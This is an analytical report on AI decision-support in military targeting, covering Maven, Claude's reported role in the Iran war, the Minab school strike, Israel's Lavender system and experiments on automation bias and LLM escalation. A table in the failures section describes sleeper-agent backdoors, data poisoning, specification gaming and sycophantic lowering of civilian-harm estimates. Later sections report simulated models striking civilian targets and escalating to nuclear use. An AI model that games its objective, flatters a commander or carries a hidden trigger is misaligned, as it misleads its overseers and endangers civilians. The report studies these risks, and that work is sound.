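After finding a flaw, defenders write a repair, test that it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it, while attackers keep the flaw secret and find a way to use it against a particular target. Their work still overlaps to some extent, because defenders run simulated attacks on their own networks. An outside observer who sees only that a state is good at finding flaws can't tell whether it plans to repair or exploit them. Publishing repairs is one of the few visible signs of defensive intent, though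 a state could publish repairs for some flaws and keep the others secret.

Military doctrine distinguishes defensive from offensive cyber operations by purpose and initiative. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) describes defensive operations as reactive and offensive operations as pursuing a chosen target on the actor's own initiative. At the operational level, the American definition of offensive operations includes gaining access to an adversary's systems, even if nothing is damaged. But American doctrine also includes defensive "response actions", in which defenders try to stop a threat by operating on other people's networks without the owners' permission. A team doing this might need the same access and tools as an offensive team.

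The law of armed conflict defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so calling an operation defensive doesn't exempt it from the rules that protect civilians. Governments still disagree about whether an operation that disables a computer system without causing physical damage counts as an attack.

It is also unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. If the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can still use 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws on average. That is nine flaws when each side finds 10%, 25 when better AI lets each find 50%, and nine again when each finds 90%. Equal progress on both sides can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

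If both sides use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, and the defender's repairs would leave the attacker with fewer to exploit. But repairs are rarely immediate. A hospital that takes six months to install one remains exposed during that time, no matter how quickly the defender's model found the flaw.

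## How does an analysis tool become part of a strike decision?

A program that only sorts information can influence a strike because it helps determine which possible targets an officer looks at. A headquarters planning air strikes usually has more time than an air-defence crew, and several people examine each target. But most of them work from material that other people and programs have already selected.

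### From a photograph to an order

Suppose a satellite photographs a farm near a front line. A lorry loaded with irrigation pipes is parked beside a barn, and an image model labels the lorry a rocket launcher. The table shows what happens to the picture in a simplified version of the process that American officers call the "kill chain".

| Step | What the person sees | What has already dropped out |
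|---|---|---|
| Collection | A manager sees which areas the satellite covered | The farm on other days, when the lorry was delivering pipes |
| Detection | An image analyst sees a box around the lorry, marked "rocket launcher" | Pictures in which the model found nothing |
| Fusion | An intelligence analyst sees one entry that joins the picture to a militia radio call from the same valley | Records that the software did not link to the farm, such as its business registration |
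| Ranking | A targeting officer sees the lorry as number 12 on a list | Lower-ranked candidates and much of the reasoning behind the order |
| Weapon pairing | The officer sees two combinations of aircraft and bomb, each with a damage estimate | Options the software rejected, and perhaps the option of waiting for another picture |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | A lawyer and a civilian-harm specialist see the target file and a map of nearby buildings | Civilians whom no database records |
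| Approval | A commander sees a summary, a recommended option and the reviewers' agreement | Doubts that earlier readers had but did not write down |

Anyone in the process could ask for the original picture, but by the time the file reaches the commander, it may contain little to suggest that they should.

Time pressure can narrow the choice further. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the software for new options limited to aircraft already in the area, and the only munition available has a larger blast radius. The commander must then weigh the risk of losing the target against the software's estimate of the extra danger to civilians.

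Reviewers who all read the same file may all miss the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of mistakes, independently. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of mistakes get past all three. But if the file lacks the facts needed to expose half of the mistakes, about 50% get through. A fourth reviewer with the same file would make almost no difference, but a clerk who looked up the farm's business registration might find a missing fact.

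### The Maven Smart System

The main American program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 to search drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes Maven as a decision-support system that runs image-recognition programs on data from many kinds of sensor. It highlights images for analysts to review, sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval, and stores damage assessments afterwards.

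By 2026 Maven combined more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) recounts how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's use in Iran during a Palantir conference in March. Stanley said that Maven put radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed a plan of attack with suitable munitions. Commanders could go from finding a target to acting on it by clicking on a screen. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's software also factors in weapon stocks when it recommends munitions, and uses automated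 reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

Maven therefore contributes to nearly every step in the table, so one early error could pass through all of them. It also restricts data and adapts its display to each user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies use the system, but two people discussing the same target may be looking at different evidence.

Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may be better. Analysts can correct some mistakes by reviewing the images the software highlights, but they won't find what it missed unless they also check the other images.

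The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency also comes from Probasco's study. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell supported by more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that earlier cell as the most efficient in American history. The corps, which deploys at short notice, developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

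That result is impressive, but it compares efficiency and doesn't show how often either cell chose the wrong target. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The interviewees knew the system well, though many had helped build it. The study examined how the Army developed the software and deliberately left out operational details.

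Army leaders also hoped that units using Maven would one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people divided the work and only one looked at each potential target, that person would have 72 seconds to decide. If three people had to look at each one, each person would have 24 seconds.

### What did Claude do in the Iran war?

Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, according to Klare. Public accounts of what Claude did after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 vary in detail and reliability.

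American officials speaking on the record have described AI only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said that tasks that had taken hours or days now took seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. In April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He did not explain in either statement how long those humans had to decide or what they could see.

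The more specific claims come from unnamed people. Two of them told the Washington Post that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to an extract on the link blog skybrian. Only one person claimed that combining Maven and Claude had turned weeks of planning into real-time operations. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* includes a more modest account from a source familiar with Claude's military uses, who said that Claude mainly searched and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process.

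Defense One (2026) objects to describing Maven as a "Claude-based system", because Claude is one component of a much larger program. Maven already used image recognition to find objects before Claude was added. When the Post's sources say that Maven suggested a target, it is unclear whether the suggestion came from Claude, another program or a person's search criteria.

The accounts may still be compatible. Suppose Claude summarises 200 reports about a site and leaves out one that mentions children arriving every morning. The omission makes the site look more like a target, even though Claude hasn't chosen one. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that it happened in Iran.

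CBS News reported that Anthropic's terms for government customers required humans to make any decisions about military targets. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within six months, but it was still using Claude in Iran during that period.

### How many targets?

Reports about the war often conflate the number of targets the software suggested with the number American forces struck.

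| Number | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Targets that Maven suggested while planning was under way | Two unnamed people, to the Washington Post |
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | Several news organisations and CSIS |
| More than 5,500 | Targets struck by 11 March | Admiral Cooper |
| More than 13,000 | Targets struck in the first 38 days | The White House |

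The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it probably confuses suggestions with strikes. Foreign Policy In Focus' commentary *America's AI war has no civilian stop rule* claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or only that someone used it to display a map.

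CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The pace then fell, since 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. None of the totals measures how many strikes hit the wrong target.

They also don't show how long people had studied each target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets that analysts have built up over decades. Analysts could have spent weeks examining a site on that list before a headquarters loaded it into Maven in seconds, but they might have done that work ten years earlier.

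### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites the news outlet Drop Site's count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian authorities have given totals of up to about 175.

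The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image, taken less than three months before the attack, that shows people in front of the walled-off school.

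The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, but the American public broadcaster NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the US responsible. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target.

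In the first reports on the cause, sources mostly blamed people rather than AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that "human error in wartime" was a more likely explanation than new technology. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed analysts for missing publicly available information about the school and changes in satellite images. Bloomberg later reported that one analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

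In September, unnamed officials who had worked on the Pentagon's full investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a more complicated account:

1. The school was still in the database as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
2. Someone entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
3. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. Maven had condensed hours of work on the target lists into several minutes.
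4. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why.
5. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Cuts under Hegseth had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had also chosen not to involve the specialists in planning.

On this account, over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but the officials don't say that a model mistook a school for a base. The false classification was already in the database when the site reached Maven, and people reportedly expected the software to perform a check that it apparently didn't.

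Palantir disputes even this. A spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying "intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides could be right about the facts, because software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on a feature it doesn't have.

Claude's role in the strike, if it had one, is unknown, and CBS News couldn't verify that the military had used it. It is also unclear whether commanders requested target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A civilian-harm review might not have caught the mistake, although the review team's job includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target.

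Hegseth promised in March to share the investigation's findings. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that a general from outside Central Command was to lead it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections, while both houses of Congress were considering measures to force its release. There was no sign of the report by late November. Until it appears, the finding about AI rests on unnamed people whose evidence the public can't check.

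### Gospel and Lavender

The same questions about review arose earlier, and on a larger scale, with Israel's systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly marks people. Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

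The Israeli military has described Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly and says a human analyst checks each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day. No comparable figures are public for Gospel's errors or for how long analysts spent on each recommendation.

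According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, using data such as their communications and contacts. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. After officers checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were correctly identified, the army allowed units to treat the list almost like an order. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The people wrongly marked reportedly included police officers, relatives of militants and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

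The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that cross-references sources could also produce scores, so part of the dispute may be about terminology. The disagreement over whether analysts examined each target independently is more serious, and neither side has published records that would settle it.

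The 10% that the officers described is the share of people marked by Lavender who were wrongly marked. Responsible Statecraft calls it a "false positive rate", but that term, like "false-alarm rate", means the share of civilians who were marked. In a population of about 2.3 million, a false-positive rate of 10% would put more than 220,000 civilians on the list. If the officers' sample was representative, the rate was less than 0.2%, which still means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the target list were there by mistake.

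The comparison with Maven has limits. Maven's reported targets in Iran were mostly military sites, and American officials haven't described anything like a score for every resident. The review times aren't directly comparable either, because the 20 seconds in Gaza was one officer's time on one person, while the "several minutes" in Iran was how long much of the work on target lists took.

### How decision-support systems can fail

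Rosen and Anderson-Samways separate technical failures from institutional ones. They say researchers have observed all seven technical failures in the table in experiments with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that the same failures could plausibly affect military systems, but don't report any from an actual operation.

| Technical failure, seen only in experiments | How it might affect targeting |
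|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An enemy corrupts training data, so the model learns a subtle error |
| Adversarial manipulation | False sensor data makes a civilian vehicle look military |
| Sleeper agent | A tampered model passes its tests, then recommends allied forces as targets when a trigger appears |
| Specification gaming | A model rewarded for confirmed targets favours easy, unimportant ones |
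| Goal misgeneralisation | A model trained to follow standard doctrine performs badly against irregular fighters |
| Sycophancy | A model gives a commander who wants to strike a lower estimate of civilian harm |
| Escalation bias | A model recommends a strike that makes tactical sense but widens the war |

The first three require an enemy with access to the model, its training data or its sensors, but the others can occur without sabotage. Sycophancy would be particularly hard to notice in a headquarters, because the person best placed to question the estimate also wanted to hear it.

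The institutional failures don't depend on frontier AI. Besides automation bias, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list confirmation bias, where people accept output that fits what they already believe, and cognitive offloading, where they leave the reasoning to the machine. They also warn of deskilling. An analyst who has spent three years approving summaries may no longer be able to assess a site from the original images, even with plenty of time.

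The officials' account of Minab fits this second group better than the first. They describe an old record, a hurried staff and a mistaken belief about what the software would check. More secure models would do little about any of these. Nobody has reported a poisoned model or a sycophantic estimate, although such technical failures could be harder to detect and might never appear in an investigation.

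### Could these tools protect civilians?

People make fatal targeting mistakes without AI. After an American strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in February 2024, a US military spokesperson told The Independent and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, that there was no indication AI had been used in the targeting. Probasco describes the manual process that Maven replaces as inefficient and prone to error, with people collecting data, matching munitions and seeking permission step by step.

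Software could be especially useful for finding facts that contradict a target file. Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included the school in Minab. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target files with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies, though there are no public figures on how many it missed.

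A program that flags doubtful targets could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 mistakes. The program flags eight of the mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of the valid targets, for a total of about 58 flags. At half an hour per flag, analysts would need 29 hours, compared with 500 hours to examine the whole list. They could give far more attention to the doubtful cases, but two mistakes would remain among the unflagged targets. If officers took the absence of a flag as proof that a target was valid, those two might be more likely to be approved than they would have been without the program.

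The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk, according to Lawfare. ProPublica reports that the wider programme had around 200 staff and called for real-time mapping of civilians near a target. Software could update such a map far faster than a person, but someone has to be available to act on it. Hegseth cut the staff of the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%.

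Whether better accuracy means fewer deaths also depends on how many strikes the tool makes possible. Suppose it cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. If its speed leads commanders to strike 1,000 targets when they would otherwise have struck only 100, mistaken strikes rise from two to five. If they would have struck the same 1,000 targets anyway over a longer period, mistaken strikes fall from 20 to five.

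Commanders seem likely to want this speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software intended to produce options even faster. The same technology could also search for evidence against each option within seconds, but analysts would still need 29 hours to check the 58 flagged targets, and the commander would have to be willing to wait.

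## What have experiments shown about people and language models in military decisions?

Experiments can show whether advice from software changes a person's decision, which investigators of a mistaken strike can rarely determine. Experimenters ask people for a decision, then offer advice and record who changes their mind. They can also give one language model different crisis scenarios and compare its choices. Most of these experiments use simple tasks or imaginary wars, so they are better at showing that the setting affects decisions than at predicting how often a real headquarters will make mistakes.

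### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of a military aircraft and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a second opinion, and participants could change their answer.

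The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether its advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations.

How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. Those with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they learn more. People with more confidence in their own ability also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25%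 for those who got none right.

Changing an answer could be reasonable, because the advice was often correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them would have been sensible to follow a reliable adviser.

Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. But these rounds gave participants less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came last, so the result can't show how much time pressure mattered by itself.

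### Did military training help?

Horowitz, Kahn and a colleague at the US Military Academy at West Point gave the same test to 236 cadets in 2025. *What is Human in Judgment* compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In a separate analysis of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

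This is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't prove that military training helped. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they may have been more careful before they arrived. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group, and they took the test three years later, after AI tools had become more common. Randomly giving half of a class extra training would be a better test.

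The evidence for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which would give about 520 rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

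Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Trusting a well-tested tool is normally sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer could make the same mistake by trusting a tool that passed its tests in a very different setting.

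The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It didn't measure how often people fail to act because a system raises no alarm, which would matter more to the crew at a besieged base.

### Time pressure and explanations

The clearest evidence on time pressure is medical. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that participants relied on the AI significantly more when they had to hurry. Time pressure also seemed to worsen the effects of wrong advice. But the AI's help appeared to offset some of the accuracy people lost by rushing, so taking the tool away from a busy user could cause mistakes too. Examining a tissue sample is quite like examining a satellite image, except that an adversary may have disguised what the satellite image shows.

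*What is Human in Judgment* cites research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of an AI's advice can increase misplaced trust, though the West Point experiment didn't test this. Tools that prompt people to check the answer independently seem to work better. The paper also cites a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry that analysts will stop checking a model that is almost always right.

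### Which targets do language models choose?

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries in a series of crises. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Those models are now old, but researchers still use the experiment's design.

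Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute adapted it for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which tests whether models choose unlawful or very harmful targets. Each simulation began with an air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. One model controlled all six unnamed countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian targets and dual-use infrastructure such as bridges and power stations.

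The benchmark has two legal measures. One counts strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals. These strikes appear to break the rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The other counts strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful depending on the circumstances. To measure moral risk, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Each number is the average of three historical attacks. He then calculated the average for each model's strikes and the worst strike in each simulation.

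| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Every model attacked civilians at least sometimes, and all three chose more harmful strikes towards the end. But each simulation involved 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns. Choosing at random from the list would produce 42 strikes on civilians on average, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. A military still couldn't accept a planning tool that recommended bombing a hospital once in a few hundred choices, though a lawyer would probably notice such an obvious violation.

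The choice of model mattered more than the region. LLaMA-3.1 made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, while GPT-4o's count wasn't clearly different from either. Region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 hit dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea in an otherwise identical crisis. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

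Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The list also labelled every target correctly, so the benchmark tests whether a model will choose a target labelled as civilian, but not whether it will notice when a civilian target is mislabelled as military. In Minab, the database reportedly recorded a school as a military facility, so a model that never knowingly chose a school could still have recommended that strike.

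### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but didn't have to follow through. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack.

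Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games, but in every game with a deadline. Claude escalated to similarly high levels with or without a deadline, but often failed to predict the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

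GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe this as its choice, but the main text explains that GPT-5.2 had chosen slightly less extreme actions, which the accident rule then escalated to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's greater escalation under deadlines to time pressure, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. GPT-5.2 faced tests of an alliance or a shift in power between rivals when it had no deadline, and crises such as a fear of nuclear attack or the collapse of its government when it had one. Those crises might have caused more escalation anyway. Payne acknowledges this problem, but thinks time pressure is the better explanation because the pattern appeared across several scenarios.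 Playing each scenario many times, with and without a deadline, would show whether the deadline itself increases escalation.

The rules also rewarded escalation. A model that kept the peace but lost territory could lose the game, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can become much more aggressive in some settings, but not how a model advising a real government would behave if instructed to put avoiding war first.

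### The same model, asked once

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on individual questions instead of long games. The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also helps build military planning software. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios and put different nuclear-armed countries in the same situation. Each model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. It answered each version of a question five times, with the options in random order.

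Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study. The rates differ partly because each game involved many decisions. Games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would do so at least once in about 20% of 11-turn games, but GPT-5.2 did so in every game with a deadline. The opponent's behaviour, the deadline and the rules for winning probably explain much of the remaining difference.

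Smaller changes to the question also affected the answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the figure by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for DeepSeek, but had no significant effect on five of the models. These effects were much smaller than the change Payne found, perhaps because sentences added to a single question put less pressure on a model than a losing position in a long game.

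The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asks only once cannot see this variation. The variation also makes Payne's results less certain, because each pair of models played only six games.

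Asking a model several times isn't enough to show that it is safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and most often recommended no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers.

Limiting models to a fixed list of answers can make them look less cooperative than they are. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original list did not offer as an option. A similar change to Payne's or Drinkall's simulations would show how much the available actions affected their results.

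### Would officers follow the advice?

Experiments on language models usually treat a model's recommendation as a decision, but experiments on people suggest that many users would reject it. Even in the comparison group, when the AI was wrong in an easier round, participants followed it less than one time in five. This willingness to reject advice offers some protection against a model that occasionally recommends something reckless.

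However, bad advice is easier to reject when the evidence is visible. People in the aircraft experiments could look at the wings again. The experiments didn't test advice such as a language model telling an officer that a nuclear threat will make an enemy retreat. The officer has nothing equally simple to check, and the model can supply several plausible reasons for its recommendation.

Time pressure might make both the model and the officer less reliable, but none of the experiments tested a model and its user together under a deadline. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model recommends an unjustified strike in 2% of cases and officers approve a tenth of those recommendations. One case in 500 would end in an unjustified strike. If a deadline doubled both rates, that would rise to one in 125.

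A good test record could make the problem worse. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would probably describe it as cautious. The cadets were more willing to follow advice from a tool they believed was well tested, so they might trust GPT-5.2 even in a crisis with a deadline, which its tests had not covered.

It is unclear whether experienced officers would do better than the models. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But their own benchmark and Drinkall's have no human results for comparison. Like the models, officers might give inconsistent answers, or choose harmful targets from a list with so many of them.

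A volunteer who misidentifies an aircraft in an online survey puts nobody in danger. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or leave them too frightened and tired to check at all. The cadets also worked alone and had never commanded troops in battle, while a trained crew has routines and colleagues. Colleagues don't always help, though, and the crew of the Vincennes repeated false reports about the airliner's height.

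The models, too, were tested outside the setting in which a military would normally use them. A military version may have different instructions, access to classified documents and tools for checking facts, and a lawyer or intelligence analyst may read its output before a commander does. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to test these complete systems separately.

A more realistic experiment would give trained staff the software they use at work and plant errors in some of its recommendations. Teams would work on the same cases with different deadlines, and some would have no AI. The experiment could also test the effect of orders. *What is Human in Judgment* warns that standard procedures that call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants can lead to bad results even if no individual is prone to automation bias.

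## Why do the tasks given to a military system grow over time?

An officer who trusts a well-tested tool may be using it for a job its testers never considered. People often add such jobs to military systems over the years, usually for sensible reasons.

Critics of surveillance and data policy call a similar pattern function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The system ends up doing a different kind of work, but people treat the change as more of the same. Innovation also changes what a system does. Function creep raises an extra worry, according to a summary of the argument in The Living Library, a research digest, because people don't acknowledge that the change is big enough to need discussion.

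Function creep is narrower than scope growth, which also includes adding users or connections without changing the type of work. At the air base with the drone siren, adding ten cameras extends the same protection. But if gunners start using the recorded drone tracks to shell the launch crews, the software has become a targeting tool, even if a technician only had to copy some files.

### Did anyone assess the new use?

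To tell a careful extension from creep, it is more useful to check whether someone assessed the new use separately than whether an official approved it, because an official can sign a form without examining what will change. Before the change, a person with the power to refuse it should have looked at how often the system errs in the new task, who gets hurt when it does, how long people have to notice the error, and what the system's new connections and permissions allow it to do.

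The table applies this test to the gunners' plan.

| | Someone assessed the new use | Nobody assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters approved it | Engineers first measure how closely the tracks point to known launch sites | Headquarters agrees because the siren has worked well |
| Headquarters did not approve it | The unit runs careful trials but tells nobody | A technician copies the files in a busy week, and the gunners keep asking for more |

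A missing assessment may be hardest to notice when headquarters has approved the plan, because the signature looks like evidence of a review. A unit that ran its own trials without approval has broken the rules but may know more about the risk.

Outsiders can rarely apply the test with confidence. Armed forces publish few of their assessments, so the absence of a public one doesn't prove that none was made.

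### Why each step seems reasonable

Cost is the simplest reason to reuse a system. Suppose a new system built to find launch crews would cost $20 million and take three years, while using the siren's tracks would cost $200,000 and take a month. The new system might be much better, but the commander could have the cheaper option before the next attack.

The siren's record also makes the plan look safe. Suppose it has detected 300 drones in a row. That is good evidence that it detects drones reliably, since a detector that missed 1% of them would have only about a 5% chance of such a run. But it is almost no evidence that the system can accurately locate where the drones took off. An error of 200 metres doesn't matter for a warning, but it could send a shell into a house. The US Army made a similar leap when its experience against missiles in 1991 made it more confident in Patriot's automation.

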